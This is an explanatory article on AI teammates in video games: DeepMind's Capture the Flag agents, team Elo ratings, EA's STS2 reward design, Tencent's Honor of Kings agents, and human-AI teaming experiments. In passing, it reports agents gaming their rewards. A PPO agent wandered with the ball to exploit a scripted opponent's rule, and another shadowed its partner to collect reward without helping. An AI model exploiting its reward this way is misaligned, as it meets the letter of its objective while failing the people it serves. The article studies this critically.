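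For a later test, DeepMind trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a lag comparable to the reaction times reported for video game players. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, strong players won 21% of their matches against these agents, intermediate players won 12%, and two professional games testers won 30%. The delayed agents and people made similar numbers of tags, but the agents picked up, recovered and captured more flags. Some press accounts wrongly described the delay as part of the original tournament.

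The delay test rules out quick reflexes as the main explanation for the agents' advantage. It doesn't show whether the advantage came from teamwork or from finding their way through mazes, since either would produce more captures without more tags.

The testers also exposed a weakness that the average scores don't show. On one complex map that the agents had not seen in training, the testers consistently beat the undelayed agents after six hours of practice. They watched which routes the agents preferred, mapped them, and guided each other around them to the flag. When DeepMind switched to a new random map for every match, this method stopped working and the testers' win rate was the 25% mentioned earlier. IEEE Spectrum noted that the success on the fixed map appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* article itself.

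People who played the same map for six hours could learn from their defeats, but the agents could not, because their networks did not change during these matches. Real teammates, and real opponents in a long contest, are more like the testers on the fixed map than like strangers in a single match. A teammate will come to know the agent's routes and may plan around them, but none of the 40 participants had time for that in seven matches with changing partners.

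### Were the agents better collaborators?

In a survey after the tournament, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. DeepMind's announcement reports this finding in one sentence, without the survey questions or scores. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI agents are better than humans at being your teammate* reported that players called the programs better teammates than most people, a broader claim than DeepMind's.

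The blind design makes the survey more credible. In many studies, people know that their partner is a machine, and their opinion of machines affects their rating. Participants in this survey were not told, though some may have guessed from the way a player moved.

Participants may have rated the agents as more collaborative because they won more often with them. The agents were much stronger players than the people, and people tend to think well of a teammate after a win. Suppose, for illustration, that participants call their partner collaborative after 70% of wins and 30% of losses, whoever the partner is. Against two average people, a person paired with another average person would win half the time and call that partner collaborative in 50% of matches. Paired with an agent, the same person would win about 96% of the time, by the ratings used in the next part, and call the agent collaborative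 in 68% of matches. The agent would score 18 percentage points higher even though the example assumes both partners collaborate equally well.

Comparing ratings separately among wins and among losses would remove much of this, as would the control suggested earlier, an equally skilled agent that ignores its teammate. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a design better suited to the question. Its five AI partners differ in how, and how much, they adapt to a person's actions, and the experimenters record team performance separately from the traits people perceive and the partner they choose.

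The distinction between collaborating and winning is arguably artificial in Capture the Flag, because a partner who returns the flag and waits at the right base is doing both. A participant can reasonably rate that partner highly, but the rating then adds little to the score and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence of good teamwork. Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends* quotes Jaderberg as saying, "How you define teamwork is not something I want to tackle."

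The available survey evidence suggests only that people who didn't know their partner was a machine did not find it a bad partner.

### What the team ratings predict

An Elo rating is a skill number fitted to match results, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The system comes from chess, where one player meets one other. Jaderberg and colleagues extended it to teams by adding up the ratings of the members. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the ratings of the blue players and ψ₃ and ψ₄ those of the red players, then

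*D* = (ψ₁ + ψ₂) − (ψ₃ + ψ₄) and P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Only differences matter, so DeepMind fixed the scale by giving one of the stronger scripted bots a rating of 1,000. The fully trained agent reached nearly 1,600. For the average person, take 1,050 as a working assumption. The formula then gives:

| Blue team | Red team | *D* | Blue's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Two agents | −1,100 | 0.2% |
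| Person and agent | Two agents | −550 | 4% |
| Person and agent | Two people | +550 | 96% |

In the second row, the agent on the blue team cancels one of the agents on the red team, leaving one person against one agent. The predicted 4% is close to the 5% that DeepMind observed. A 5% chance corresponds to a gap of about 512 points, which would put the person at 1,088 if the agent is at 1,600. The prediction is not very sensitive to the person's assumed rating. It would be 5.3% at 1,100 and 3.1% at 1,000.

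At the ratings in the first row, two people should beat two agents about once in 560 matches. The whole tournament had fewer matches than that, which explains why nobody saw it happen. People beat the agents only with an agent on their side, as expected when a strong player replaces a weak one, so the finding doesn't require any special chemistry between human and machine to explain it.

The close match between 4% and 5% can't establish that mixed teams worked together about as well as other teams, because adding up ratings treats each player's contribution as the same with any partner. To account for how well partners fit, the model would need another term for each pair, positive when the two players complement each other and negative when they get in each other's way.

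An additive rating can hide the effect of combining different players, as in the previous section's invented example of attackers and defenders. Two attackers won 45% of their matches and two defenders won 40% against the same opponents, which puts the teams 35 and 70 rating points below those opponents. Under the additive formula, a team with one of each should fall halfway between, at 53 points below, and win 42% of its matches. In the example it won 60%, which corresponds to a rating 123 points higher than predicted. That difference comes from the combination of players, but an additive rating can only count it as error or as individual skill.

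The evidence is also somewhat circular, because DeepMind estimated its human players' ratings from the tournament itself, in which many of them had agents as partners. If people and agents had worked together badly, this would have partly lowered the people's ratings, and the formula would still have fitted fairly well. A proper test would rate people only from matches without agent teammates, use those ratings to predict the results of mixed teams, and look for a consistent gap between predicted and actual results.

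The tournament was a poor place to look for an effect of good fit between teammates, because the agents were too strong. If good fit doubled a mixed team's odds of winning, about the size of the effect in the attacker-and-defender example, the team's chance of beating two agents would rise from 4% to just under 8%. An experimenter would need roughly 270 such matches to detect that change reliably. Against opponents of equal strength, the same improvement would raise the chance from 50% to 67%, and about 70 matches would be enough. Matches with weaker agents, or with stronger opponents for the all-human teams, would have been more useful for studying cooperation than the lopsided matches that made the headlines.

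The software also used the additive rule during training to decide which agents should copy which, by rating teams made up of two copies of the same agent. Because the ratings came from matches with random partners, this favoured agents that did well on average with the rest of the population. But copying also made the population more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping it diverse among the limits of their method. Thirty agents descended from a few successful ones are less varied than thirty unrelated players would be, and ad hoc teamwork depends on that variety.

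### From Dota 2 to League of Legends

In the same years, OpenAI was working on a larger team game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 its system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, according to lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"* (2025). At the same event, OpenAI put people and agents on the same side for a show match, although the agents had trained only with each other. This was a demonstration with a handful of well-known players and no comparison group. It showed that such a team could play a recognisable game of Dota 2, but not how good the agents were as partners. DeepMind's tournament is much better evidence of that, despite its small size, because teams were random and players didn't know which of the others were agents.

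Both systems needed an enormous amount of practice at a single game. The general game-playing agents that followed are meant to handle many. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, builds on the company's Gemini language model and takes instructions from a person inside a range of three-dimensional games, some of them new to it. NitroGen, from Nvidia and its partners, learned by imitating about 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than a thousand games. An agent that understands spoken requests could agree with its partner on who should defend, which the Capture the Flag agents could not do. But following a request is a different skill from reading a partner's movements in a fast match, and an agent may have only one of them. The main evidence for these systems is the number of games and tasks they can manage, which is weak evidence of how well they would play in random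 teams with people against human opponents.

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed that Grok 5 play the best human team at League of Legends, another five-against-five game, in 2026. He also said that Grok 5 could play any game after reading the instructions and experimenting. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would watch the screen through a camera, with no data from the game itself, and its reactions and clicking speed would stay within human limits. DeepMind had tried to settle the question of reflexes by handicapping its agents after the event, whereas Musk's conditions would apply such limits from the start.

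T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third consecutive world title, accepted at once. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, had offered to discuss it with Musk, and that the date and line-up were still undecided. According to Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025), Grok 5 was expected to be released in the first quarter of 2026.

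As of early December 2026, the match does not appear to have taken place. There is no news report of it in English or Korean, and Games of Legends' *T1 stats in Worlds 2026 Main Event* lists only regular competitions among T1's events for the year. The list is weak evidence by itself, since a statistics site might leave out an exhibition.

If the match goes ahead, an all-machine team will play an all-human one. A win for Grok 5 would show that a general model can coordinate five characters, or five copies of itself, under human limits on sight and speed. Testing whether it makes a good teammate would require giving one of its team's five places to a person.

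## Simulations of AI teammates built to complement a player

Researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of EA Sports FC, wanted an AI teammate that would fit one particular person, whereas DeepMind's agents learned to play with whichever partner the software gave them. According to *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), the teammate should defend if the person likes to attack, and attack if the person defends.

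EA wanted agents to test unfinished games and to play with or against its customers. Neither job requires the strongest possible player. People find an opponent with impossibly fast reactions unfair and quickly get bored of one that always loses. The researchers therefore judged agents on their style of play as well as their skill.

### Electronic Arts' simplified team sport

The experiments used the Simple Team Sports Simulator, or STS2, where two teams of equal size try to get a ball past each other's goal line. An agent receives every player's position and velocity, along with who has the ball, and chooses one of six actions: move left, right, forward or backward, pass, or shoot. STS2 leaves out the details of movement and ball control. A companion paper, *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019), says the group planned to teach those separately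 by having agents imitate human players.

No people played in these matches. Scripted bots controlled the opponents and, at first, the agent's partner. A low-skill bot stood in for a novice, and an agent that had already learned to attack stood in for a skilled attacker.

DeepMind used evolution to tune its agents' rewards, but the EA group set its agents' rewards by hand, starting with one-on-one matches. An agent that received +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding did not learn to defend, and it scored only 22% of the goals against a scripted bot after the equivalent of about five years of play. When the researchers added +0.8 for gaining the ball and −0.8 for losing it, the agent's share of the goals rose to 80%.

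These results came from DQN, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, learned about ten times faster, but it once produced an agent that took the ball and wandered around its own half until time ran out. The agent could do this because the scripted opponent had a rule against chasing it there, whereas a human opponent would have gone after the ball.

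### Two against two

In the first two-against-two match, the agent received the rewards for goals, plus the 0.8 reward or penalty whenever anyone on its team gained or lost the ball. It did not learn to attack or defend, and its team lost overall.

Zhao and colleagues next based the possession reward only on the agent's own gains and losses of the ball. This produced an attacker that chased opponents, took the ball and tried to shoot. They then kept this reward and added a penalty of 0.8 whenever the partner lost the ball to the opponents. The resulting agent spent more time defending its own goal and passed to its partner to score.

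Finally, they returned to the plain individual reward and trained a new agent to partner with the attacker, which was no longer learning. The new agent became the defender, winning the ball back and passing it forward.

| Agent in training | Partner | Goals: agent | Goals: partner | Goals: opponents | Possession: agent | Possession: partner | Possession: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
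| Individual reward | Scripted bot | 54% | 20% | 26% | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Individual reward and penalty for partner's losses | Scripted bot | 20% | 46% | 34% | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| Individual reward | Trained attacker | 26% | 50% | 24% | 22% | 28% | 50% |

With the extra penalty, the agent's share of its team's goals fell from 73% to 30%, while its share of the team's possession stayed at 62%. The team as a whole had the ball more often, but its share of all goals fell from 74% to 66%.

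The two EA papers interpret the attacker differently. *Winning Isn't Everything* presents it as an agent that assists a low-skill player. The companion paper reports the same percentages but notes that the partner hardly took part in the game, and gives this as the reason for trying the extra penalty. Whether a novice would be happy with the attacker might depend on whether they mainly want to win or to play. The experiment can't settle which description is right, because a scripted bot has no preference.

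The last row of the table is the best evidence for complementary play, because changing only the partner made the same reward produce defenders instead of attackers. But the benefit was small. The new agent's figures were close to those of the scripted bot it replaced, and the team's share of goals rose only from 74% to 76%.

Each agent's role was also fixed after training, so the defender would presumably keep defending even if its human teammate was defending too. To suit any player, an agent would need to be capable of ad hoc teamwork.

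### Which player earned the reward?

The difficulty behind these results is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which actions produced a reward and, in a team, who took them. A reward shared by the whole team reflects events the agent had no part in. An individual reward avoids this but leaves out what happens to the team after the agent has acted.

A pass shows the difference. Suppose it reaches the partner with probability *p*, and the partner then loses the ball with probability *l*. Leaving goals aside, and counting only losses to the opponents, the expected possession rewards are

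team reward: −0.8 × [(1 − *p*) + *pl*]

individual reward: −0.8 × (1 − *p*).

Imagine that the partner could receive the ball in either of two places, with these made-up probabilities:

| | Short pass, partner closely marked | Long pass, partner in space |
|---|---|---|
| Pass arrives | 95% | 80% |
| Partner then loses the ball | 50% | 10% |
| Team reward | −0.42 | −0.22 |
| Individual reward | −0.04 | −0.16 |
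| Individual reward and penalty for partner's losses | −0.42 | −0.22 |

The team reward favours the long pass, which leaves the team with the ball 72% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the short pass. The individual reward favours the short pass, because the agent is not penalised if its partner loses the ball a second later. Adding the penalty for the partner's losses makes the agent prefer the long pass again.

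It is unclear from the published description of the reward whether a completed pass also counts as the agent losing the ball. If it does, either pass reduces the agent's individual reward by 0.8 whether or not it arrives, so the agent has good reason to keep the ball and shoot. That would fit the attacker's behaviour well. The extra penalty would still make the long pass the better of the two.

If the team reward favours the right pass, something else must explain its failure in STS2, possibly noise. For example, suppose chasing an opponent raises the agent's chance of winning the ball from 20% to 40%, while the partner independently wins it 30% of the time. Chasing is worth an extra 0.16 under either reward, but the partner's successes roughly double the variance of the team reward, so the agent needs about twice as much experience to detect the benefit.

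A doubling would slow learning but not prevent it. The penalty for the partner's losses also adds similar noise, and the agent that received it still learned. Zhao and colleagues left credit assignment for future work, so the failure of one training set-up is weak evidence against team rewards in general. They also tried a single policy that controlled both players at once, but it had to choose from 36 combinations of actions instead of six, and it failed too.

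A follow-up from EA and Georgia Tech got useful teamwork out of a team reward. Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, split each agent's policy into two levels. The upper level chooses a skill and keeps it for a while, and the lower level moves, passes and shoots accordingly. To assign credit, the training method splits an estimate of the whole team's future reward into a part for each agent's choice of skill. The lower level learns from

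α × team reward + (1 − α) × *p*(*z* | τ),

where *z* is the chosen skill, τ is the recorded behaviour, and *p*(*z* | τ) is the probability that a separate network assigns to the correct skill after seeing that behaviour. The weight α starts at 1 and falls as the team gets better, so agents first learn to be useful and then to make their skills recognisable.

One agent learned to wait near the opponents' goal for a rebound while a teammate took a long shot. The agents also did better than single-level agents when playing with teammates they hadn't trained with. Yang and colleagues suggest that a game could control an AI teammate by choosing its skill, for instance by switching it to attacking when a person attacks. But the agents learned to make their skills recognisable to a neural network, and a person watching the same movements might not recognise the skill.

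### Agents that exchange commands with people

Researchers at Tencent tested AI teammates with people in *Honor of Kings*, a five-against-five mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2 and League of Legends. Players can send their teammates signals on a small map. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, trained agents to send and follow such signals. (MOBA, for multiplayer online battle arena, is the name of the genre.)

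A command in the system consists of a place, something to do there and a time limit. The map has 144 squares, and the time limit is 20 seconds. Human players complete about 80% of such plans in that time. Training had three stages. One network used recordings of top players to learn which commands people give. Another learned to carry out commands without winning less often. A third learned to estimate the value of each command it received, so that an agent could follow the best one and ignore the rest.

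Thirty experienced players tested the system, half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%. They weren't told which kind of agent they had as teammates. The opponents were always five agents that did not communicate, and the researchers lengthened the agents' total delay from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to skilled people. The human-agent teams won this share of their matches:

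| Agents on the person's team | One person (top 30%) | One person (top 1%) | Two people (top 1%) | Three people (top 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange of commands | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Follow a random command | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Follow the most valuable command | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Each person played 20 matches as the only human on the team. If these were divided evenly among the three kinds of agent, each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 matches. The margin of error would then be about 13 percentage points for the increase from 23% to 37% and about 14 for the increase from 42% to 54%. The top-level result is uncertain on its own, but the communicating agents did better in all four columns.

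The agents could not exchange commands with each other in these matches, so the improvement had to come from their exchanges with people. It is unclear how much came from agents following people and how much from people following agents. People were selective, following 73% to 79% of the commands from agents that chose well but only 36% to 41% of those from the random group.

Players rated the agents that followed random commands as slightly more responsive than the silent agents, but liked them much less overall. Players in the top 30% gave the random-command agents 1.3 out of 5, the silent agents 2.7 and the selective agents 4.3. Obeying a person's signal at the wrong moment can lose the match, which apparently bothered the players.

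### Raising a person's own results

In a second Tencent study, *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, the game's rating of individual performance, got more votes than winning. The researchers therefore retrained a strong agent called Wukong to help a person achieve four individual goals: a high MVP score, more highlights such as double kills, more participation in team fights and more resources.

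Simply adding the person's rewards to the agent's own caused a problem that the researchers call human-agent credit assignment. People achieve some of their goals without help, so an agent can collect those rewards without doing anything useful. In simulated matches, an agent trained this way followed its partner around all game, and its team won far less often.

The solution was to measure what the agent adds. The researchers first estimated *V*ₕ(*s*), the future reward that a person can expect in situation *s* when playing with the original Wukong agents. The gain from an action *a* is then

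Δ(*s*, *a*) = E[*G*ₕ | *s*, *a*] − *V*ₕ(*s*),

where *G*ₕ is the person's future reward after the agent takes that action. If a person could expect 5 points anyway and can expect 6 when the agent leaves a monster for them to kill, the gain is 1. The training compares each action's gain with the average among helpful actions, so an action that adds nothing earns no credit for helping. Half of the training matches used teams made up entirely of agents, to preserve their ability to win.

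During training, a fixed program that played at the level of the top 1% took the person's place. The retrained agents then played with 30 people, again from two skill levels, who played 20 matches each without knowing which agents they had:

| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: retrained | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
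| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Overall rating, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players from the top 30% did better on all four individual goals with the retrained agents than players from the top 1% did with Wukong. One participant wrote that the Wukong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

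The drop in win rate is less certain than the table suggests. If each kind of agent played half of the 600 matches, the overall win rate fell 4.7 points, from 43% to 38.3%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The human matches alone are compatible with no drop, but simulated tests with 10,000 games per agent also found a slight one, so some drop is likely.

Participants were paid $5 per game plus $2 for each win, and they still preferred the retrained agents. The bonus is a weak test of how much they cared about winning, since a drop of 4.7 percentage points in the win rate costs about nine cents a game. Each team also had only one human player. With two, the agents might have to choose whose score to raise, and a player who gives up a monster for someone else's benefit may rate the team lower.

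In Gao and colleagues' method, the agent can estimate how well the match is going and help with personal goals only when that estimate is above a chosen threshold. In simulation, a higher threshold produced more wins and less help with those goals.

### Football agents in 2025 and 2026

Much recent research on football teamwork uses Google Research Football, a free simulation with full rules and teams of up to eleven. Its agents still depend on hand-made rewards. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) adds 0.05 for a successful pass and 0.0001 for each moment that a teammate has the ball, and subtracts small amounts when players crowd together or leave the field. A goal is worth 1, so twenty passes earn as much as a goal. Two defenders could earn that by passing back and forth without approaching the opponents, so the designers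 have to rely on goals remaining the easier way to earn rewards.

A newer method rewards an agent for influencing its teammates. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports that in a preliminary football test, with three attackers against three defenders and a goalkeeper, the method led to more goals, a higher proportion of passes and 42.9% less time spent holding the ball without passing. The test covered only ten episodes, and all the attackers were agents. It shows that the reward can discourage the kind of solo play seen in STS2, but a human teammate might not make the runs that those passes depend on.

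People can also take part as coaches. In *M3HF* (2025), they watch agents play and give feedback over several rounds, which is used to train the agents to work together better. For five-a-side football, they typically saw the first minute of a match. The trained teams outperformed those from standard methods, but a coach may judge a team differently from someone playing on it.

EA has since put a learning agent into a commercial football game. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, trained a goalkeeper for EA Sports FC 25, and EA adopted the method for the next release in the series. A professional goalkeeper helped design the training situations and the reward. The agent is rewarded for saves and penalized for unnecessary movement, which would tire a human goalkeeper but not the program.

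In an automatic test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper saved 73%, compared with 66% for the scripted one. An experienced player then played 400 short games without knowing which goalkeeper was in goal. The new goalkeeper conceded in 25% of its games and the scripted one in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The player found the new goalkeeper's movement much more realistic. The player faced the goalkeeper as an opponent, so the test did not measure how well it works with a human defender on its own team.

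### What a simulated partner can stand in for

Simulated partners make it practical to find bad rewards. The Tencent researchers ran 10,000 matches for each agent they compared, which would take a person 2,500 hours at about 15 minutes a match. The simulations revealed that one agent followed its partner everywhere before any participant had to play with it. The main simulation results also held with people. Agents that chose commands well beat silent agents, which beat those that chose at random, both in all-agent matches and in teams of agents and people. The retrained Wukong agents improved individual results for the simulated player and then for real players, including players well below the simulated player's level.

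Those predictions came from elaborate substitutes for human players, including a program that plays like a highly skilled person, but STS2's bots followed only a handful of rules. An agent trained with them may learn to exploit a gap in the rules, as the wandering PPO agent did, and its success is then weak evidence of how it would perform with people. Sestini and colleagues raise a similar concern about the usual practice of training an agent against built-in programs or copies of itself. They suggest that data from human players could cover more of the situations that arise in real matches, though it is unclear how to learn from players who differ so much.

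Even a good imitation of a person usually stays fixed while the agent learns. A real player may stop passing to a teammate who never passes back, or start leaving the defence to one who always covers it. A simulated partner also can't report whether it enjoyed the match. Wukong won at least as often with human teammates as its retrained version did, and only the participants' ratings showed how much less they enjoyed playing with it. The agent that followed its partner everywhere never played with people, so nobody knows whether some of them would have liked being followed.

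People could directly test EA's idea of a complementary teammate. If it is right, players who like to attack should do better, or enjoy the match more, with the defending agent, and players who like to defend should do so with the attacking agent. If both groups did best with the same agent, the more likely explanation would be that it is the better player.

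## Controlled experiments with people and AI teammates

The Tencent trials compared agents trained in different ways. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers usually vary only one habit of an AI teammate, such as how often it goes for the ball or whether it speaks, and keep the rest of the match the same. If they assign people to versions of the teammate at random, any difference between the groups in how people play or feel comes from the habit or from chance.

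### Who controls the teammate and what people believe

A human and an AI teammate behave differently, and people also react to knowing which is which. Experimenters can separate these two effects because what they tell participants doesn't have to be true:

| | Participants believe it is a person | Participants believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A person controls it** | Ordinary match between people | Wizard of Oz study |
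| **A program controls it** | Program passed off as a person | Ordinary match with an AI |

Let *Y*(*c*, *b*) be the average of some measure, such as how much people blame their teammate for a defeat, when *c* controls the teammate and participants believe it is *b*. The difference between ordinary AI and human teammates then splits into two parts:

*Y*(AI, AI) − *Y*(person, person) = [*Y*(AI, AI) − *Y*(AI, person)] + [*Y*(AI, person) − *Y*(person, person)].

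The first bracket is the effect of the label, since the same program plays both times. The second is the effect of behaviour.

In a series of experiments published in 2011 and 2012, Tim Merritt, Kevin McGee and colleagues had participants play a simple cooperative game with a program, which the researchers sometimes presented as another person. People were readier to blame the teammate for failure when they thought it was artificial. In a related experiment, players could draw an enemy's fire away from their teammate. Most said they had done this more for the teammate they thought was a person, but according to the game's logs they had done it more for the one they thought was an AI. A study that relied on the questionnaire would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

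McGee also worked on a game called Defend the Pass. According to Hughes and Habli, the person decides where to place the AI teammate, and the teammate destroys the monsters. Ong, McGee and Chuah changed what players could see of a computer teammate on the screen, but not the program or its label, to test whether players would treat it differently.

A *Wizard of Oz study*, like the one mentioned earlier with Overcooked! 2, falls in the upper right cell of the table. The hidden person, or wizard, normally follows a script for what to do or say in each situation. Afterwards, the researchers ask whether participants suspected anything and then explain the deception. The method lets a team without programmers study an AI teammate, and it lets any team study abilities that no program has yet.

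Having a human "wizard" play the AI teammate makes these experiments harder to control. Wizards adapt to their partners without meaning to, so the "same" AI may behave differently with a friendly participant and a silent one. They also improve with practice, so if a laboratory runs all the sessions of one condition first, the second condition gets a more skilled teammate. Randomising the order of sessions solves that problem, but a wizard who knows what the researchers hope to find can still bias the result. Wizards also rarely make the mistakes a program might, such as driving into the same wall five times in a row, so these studies can make AI teammates look more sensible than they are.

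Language models can now handle conversation that used to require a wizard, a person secretly playing the part of the AI. Researchers still have a reason to use a wizard in a fast game, where the teammate must talk and play well at the same time.

### Trust, workload and acceptance

Most of these experiments measure trust with a questionnaire. Participants rate how much they agree with statements such as "I could rely on my teammate", and the researchers average the answers. Researchers can also use game logs to study trust through players' behaviour. For example, a player who leaves the ball to an AI teammate in front of their own goal is relying on it, even if their questionnaire answers suggest otherwise.

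*Workload* is the effort a person feels a task demands. The standard questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. *Acceptance* usually means willingness to have the AI on the team or to work with it again. A person can rate the same AI well on one of trust, workload and acceptance and poorly on another. For example, a player may trust a teammate to score but not want it on the team because it never passes.

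Ratings also depend on the result of the match. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports 21 games of a chess variant in which one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece and the other, the "hand", chooses the move. Participants could switch roles with their AI partner during the game, and did so on 405 of 1,167 moves. Winners gave the AI an average trust score of 3.36, compared with 2.44 for those who lost or drew.

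The difference is large, but the sample is only 13 winners and eight others. With a standard deviation of 1.3 across the group, the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. The study's figures also contradict its description of all participants as dissatisfied with the AI's performance, because an average of 2.72 with a standard deviation of 1.73 requires some scores well above the middle of the scale.

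The correction suggested earlier for DeepMind's survey was to compare winners only with winners. This works best when the result is mostly luck, and it can mislead when the feature under study affects who wins. Suppose a talkative AI helps weak players win matches they would otherwise have lost. The winners with the talkative AI would then include more weak players than the winners with a silent one, so the two groups would not be comparable. It is better to adjust the opponents so that everyone wins about half the time.

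### How much of the play the AI takes

Teammates in Rocket League share one ball, so the more one of them plays it, the less the other can. In *Examining the impact of varying levels of AI teammate influence*, Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of sharing in teams of one person and one AI. They varied how much influence the AI had over the team's shared resources and whether that influence grew or shrank over time.

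Flathmann and colleagues found that people improved when the AI gradually did less of the work, but their improvement stalled when it gradually did more. A highly influential AI could also make people feel more mental workload, even though it was doing more of the work. A likely reason is that a person playing beside a very active AI-controlled car must keep predicting where it will go, both to stay out of its way and to cover the space it leaves.

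At least three explanations could account for the improvement. The AI may have carried the team while the person learned. The person may have tried harder once the AI began doing less. Or the person may have had more chances to score. To illustrate the last explanation with invented numbers, suppose the team has 40 touches in a match and the person scores once in every ten of their own touches. If the AI's share of touches falls from 70% to 30%, the person's touches rise from 12 to 28 and their goals from 1.2 to 2.8, without any gain in skill.

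The same arithmetic matters when a person's goal count stays flat. If the AI's share rises from 30% to 70%, a person whose skill stays the same should drop from 2.8 goals to 1.2. Someone who still scores 2.8 goals has more than doubled their scoring rate, to about 23% of touches. A flat goal count could therefore hide a lot of learning, while a flat rate per touch would mean there was none. To test for learning, an experimenter could end every session with an identical match, in which all participants have the same AI teammate with the same share of the ball. If the people whose AI had taken less of the ball over time still did better in this match, they had learned something they could carry over.

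The changes in performance and workload did not consistently make people more willing to accept the AI. In interviews and written answers, people accepted an AI that used its influence to help them reach their own goals, which were not always the team's. Similarly, Tencent's players preferred agents that raised their individual scores. *Human-AI Collaboration* also found that people preferred agents that took their actions into account over agents built only to maximise performance, and that agents could do this without lowering the team's score.

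*Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 participants actively adjusted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. Developers usually try to build agents that adapt to people, and Flathmann and McNeese argue that they should also design for people adapting to agents.

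This finding complicates any test of an agent's teamwork, because a good result may come mostly from the human players, who notice that the agent always attacks and stay back to defend. To find out whose adaptation matters, an experimenter could pair each agent with an imitation of a human player that is built from recordings and doesn't adapt, then compare the results with those of real participants.

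A laboratory study with sixty people can reliably detect only fairly large effects. If they are split into two equal groups, each playing with a different version of the AI, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. For scores with a standard deviation of 200 points, the group averages would have to differ by about 150 points. The study can detect much smaller effects if each person plays with every version, because each participant serves as their own comparison. But people get better or more tired as the session goes on, so the order of the versions has to vary from person to person.

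### When adapting becomes social influence

In a second Rocket League study, *Empirically Understanding the Potential Impacts and Process of Social Influence in Human-AI Teams* (2024), Flathmann, Duan and colleagues asked how an AI changes its human teammate's behaviour. *Social influence* is the effect that people have on each other's behaviour and attitudes without giving orders. The team again had one person and one AI. Hughes and Habli classify its leadership as shared because either player can take control of the ball and pass it back.

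Flathmann attributes an AI teammate's influence to people adapting to it. The AI takes a certain share of the play, and people change their habits as they arrange their own play around it. The AI can do this without persuading anyone or being designed to influence them. How people viewed this influence depended heavily on whether the AI's behaviour served their own motives.

An AI teammate has social influence on a player if the player's new habit lasts after the AI has gone. If the player defends only while the AI attacks, a sceptic could call that a sensible response rather than social influence. In the earlier invented game of attackers and defenders, a person who learned to stay back beside an attacking AI, and kept doing so beside a partner who also stays back, would reduce the team's chance of winning from 60% to 40%. An experiment could distinguish a lasting habit from a momentary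 response by changing the person's partner at the end.

Flathmann later put several people on the same team as an AI. The participants preferred their human teammates and paid more attention to them, but adapted their behaviour mainly to the AI. The experiments on drawing fire also found a mismatch between people's stated preferences and their behaviour.

### Messages the AI sends without being asked

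In *Investigating AI Teammate Communication Strategies* (2023), Rui Zhang and colleagues used Arma III, a realistic military shooter, for a task that involved no shooting. According to Hughes and Habli, one person and one AI had eight minutes to collect as many boxes as they could in numerical order. A player who finds box 7 can't collect it until someone has collected box 6, so the team saves time if the players tell each other what they have seen.

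The researchers varied whether the AI was *proactive*, meaning it shared information without being asked. Participants thought a proactive teammate performed better and were more satisfied with it. Yet teams with the less proactive AI improved their scores more, apparently because the person and the AI had to work together more closely. Zhang recommends that the AI volunteer information at the start, while the partners are still finding a routine, and do so less once they have one.

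A team can improve more than another and still score lower. Suppose teams with a quiet AI go from five boxes to nine, while teams with a proactive AI go from eight to ten. The teams with the quiet AI improve twice as much but are still behind. Their steeper improvement, if it continues, is attractive for a team that will work together for months, but the higher starting point matters more for strangers who meet for one match.

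The recommendation resembles the Rocket League result on receding influence, since in both cases people seem to benefit when the AI does a lot at first and less later. But the two experiments support each other only loosely. The Arma III experiment compared AIs that differed in how readily they volunteered information, so a teammate that starts out talkative and then goes quiet still needs to be tested.

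### Spoken and visual messages

Zhang and colleagues returned to Rocket League in *Verbal vs. Visual* (2024), this time with three-car teams of either one person and two AIs or two people and one AI. The AI communicated through speech in some teams and visual signals in others.

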